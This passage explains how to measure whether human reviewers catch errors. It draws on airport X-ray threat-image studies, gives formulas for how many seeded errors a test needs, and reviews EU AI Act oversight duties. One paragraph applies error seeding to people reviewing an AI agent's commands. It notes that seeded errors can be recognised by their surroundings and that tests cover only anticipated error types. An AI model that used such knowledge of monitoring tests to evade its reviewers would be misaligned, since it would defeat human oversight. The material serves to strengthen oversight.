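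The same airport ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items hidden in baggage. Those who caught more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests. A screener with a 79 percent chance of passing a covert test would have about an 85 percent chance if their hit rate on fakes were one standard deviation higher. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so someone who catches 90 percent of fakes will probably catch fewer than 90 percent of real threats.

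Comparing individual screeners takes many fakes, because some screeners happen to get easier ones. Reliability measures how consistently a test separates stronger from weaker performers, from 0 (only chance) to 1 (perfect consistency). If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90 percent. Using 200 fakes should give about 0.82. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining. If 2.9 percent of bags contain fakes, a screener sees 200 of them in about 6,900 bags.

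The system can't calculate the false-alarm rate because, when a screener rejects a bag without a fake, the records don't show whether the screener made a mistake or had a good reason, such as a large bottle of liquid. A rising hit rate could therefore mean that screeners are detecting more accurately or only that they are rejecting more bags.

### How staff learn to spot the fakes

Projected threat images can look artificial. A bomb may lie at an odd angle among items neatly arranged in a tray, or seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners with 600 projected images. Odd angles appeared in almost one image in six and made the threats easier to find, while the apparent overlaps had no clear effect. The researchers estimate that without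 the odd angles, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7.

The distortion is small, and airports can reduce it. Unrealistic images of either kind made up about 45 percent of images showing loose items in a tray, but 7 percent of images showing bags or other luggage. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest projecting fakes onto moderately complex images.

Screeners may also remember the fakes. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every item shown from four angles, and replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year. The average screener saw 345 fakes every six months, so over four years they would have seen many of the items several times. The average hit rate rose over that period, but the data cannot show whether the screeners became more skilled or learned to recognise the fakes.

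Feedback can also mislead screeners, who may conclude that a bag is safe because the system reports that a suspicious image contains no fake. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests as well.

Fakes also make threats seem much more common. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the fakes probably help screeners catch real threats. For the same reason, if a workplace uses fakes only during an annual test, the hit rate in that test may be higher than the hit rate during the rest of the year.

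Seeding an AI agent's work with errors requires more precautions. The system has to block a seeded command from running if the reviewer approves it. The errors should resemble the agent's actual mistakes, and past incidents are a good source. Seeded errors should also arrive at normal times and with a normal history, so that reviewers can't recognise them by their surroundings. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. Telling each reviewer their own results can also discourage them from leaving the work to colleagues.

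### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose that a manager wants to show that monitors catch more than 90 percent of errors. If their true hit rate were exactly 90 percent, the chance of catching 29 seeded errors in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7 percent. A perfect score on 29 therefore lets the manager say with 95 percent confidence that the hit rate exceeds 90 percent. With 28 errors, the chance would be 5.2 percent, just too high. The general formula for a test with no misses is

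number of seeded errors = ln(0.05) / ln(hit rate to beat), rounded up

where ln is the natural logarithm. A test that allows one miss has to be longer:

| Hit rate to beat | Seeded errors needed with no misses | Seeded errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The test that allows no misses is short but strict. Monitors who truly catch 95 percent of errors have only a 23 percent chance of catching 29 in a row, so they will usually fail to prove that they beat 90 percent. The manager should choose the test's length and the permitted number of misses in advance, because repeating the test until the monitors pass would make its 95 percent confidence level meaningless.

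The calculation also depends on the seeded errors being independent and representative of real ones. If ten monitors share 29 seeded errors, each sees about three, so the result describes only the team's average. A monitor who catches half of all errors would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

Comparing two hit rates takes far more seeded errors because both rates are uncertain. Suppose that the hit rate is 90 percent in the first hour of a shift and 80 percent in the last. With 29 seeded errors in each hour, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about nine points, nearly as large as the drop itself. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5 percent significance level, the manager needs roughly

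errors in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates.

| Hit rates to compare | Seeded errors in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 118 |
| 90% and 80% | 197 | 394 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 1,366 |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,840 | about 7,680 |

The last row shows why a fall of two percentage points, like the one Meuter and Lacherez found, is almost impossible to detect without as much data as an airport collects. With one seeded error in the first hour and one in the last, detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent would take 197 shifts, or about 20 each for a team of ten. Seeding more errors per hour would shorten the test, but it would also make errors more common, which could change how people monitor.

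The same formula applies when comparing two staffing levels, but errors in the same shift share the same people, traffic and time of day, so eight of them provide less information than eight from different shifts. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 between results within a shift, using eight errors per shift raises the number of errors needed for each staffing level from 197 to about 266. The manager should also assign staffing levels to shifts at random, because extra people usually come in on busy days.

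A company with too few seeded errors to compare the first and last hours of a shift can still test whether performance in the last hour is good enough. Catching 29 seeded errors in a row during that hour would show a hit rate above 90 percent.

### Warning signs in ordinary records

Ordinary records can't show what share of errors a reviewer catches, but they can help in deciding where to test. The same pattern in the records may come from poor monitoring or from a machine and a reviewer that are both doing well.

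| Pattern in the records | Possible problem | Harmless explanation | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval near 100 percent | Reviewers approve without reading | The machine is rarely wrong | Seed errors, or have an expert re-examine a random sample of approvals |
| Shrinking review times | Reviewers are skipping steps | Practice, better displays or easier cases | Compare hit rates on fast and slow reviews of similar difficulty |
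| Few overrides | Reviewers defer to the machine, or overriding is difficult | There is little to override | Check whether reviewers can override quickly and without a penalty |

The approval rate is least informative when errors are rare. If a machine makes one error in 1,000 actions, a perfect reviewer refuses only one more action than someone who approves everything without looking. A target for refusals would not fix this, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct work.

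Review times can be just as misleading. During the long sessions in Buser's airport study, screeners became faster and rejected fewer bags at both the slow and the fast pace, but their hit rate fell only at the fast pace. A manager who saw only the review times and rejection rates would have suspected a problem at the slow pace too.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on both providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

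The provider must also deliver the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits and monitor it for unexpected performance. According to the text on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to "remain aware" of possible automation bias. But awareness alone may not achieve much. In the experiments with student crews, training about automation bias did not reduce the number of problems they missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context includes the number of cases per reviewer and the length of the shift, both of which the deployer usually decides.

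Article 14's one rule about how many people must check a result applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. Either person can prevent action on a false match by refusing to confirm it. The checks must be separate, but the text does not explicitly bar the second person from knowing the first one's verdict.

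The article sets no maximum span, workload or length of watch, and no minimum hit rate. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support, but it doesn't specify how much time they need for each case. EU law is more exact for airport screeners, who have a 20-minute limit, although the evidence for that limit is weak. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but they acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand what makes it effective. A deployer will therefore have to justify its own span and shift lengths, and results from seeded errors would be much better evidence than a record of approvals.

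The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the law firm Cooley says entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, says the delay is meant to allow time to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement begins. Deployers should check the standards and guidelines for advice on workload and staffing as they appear.
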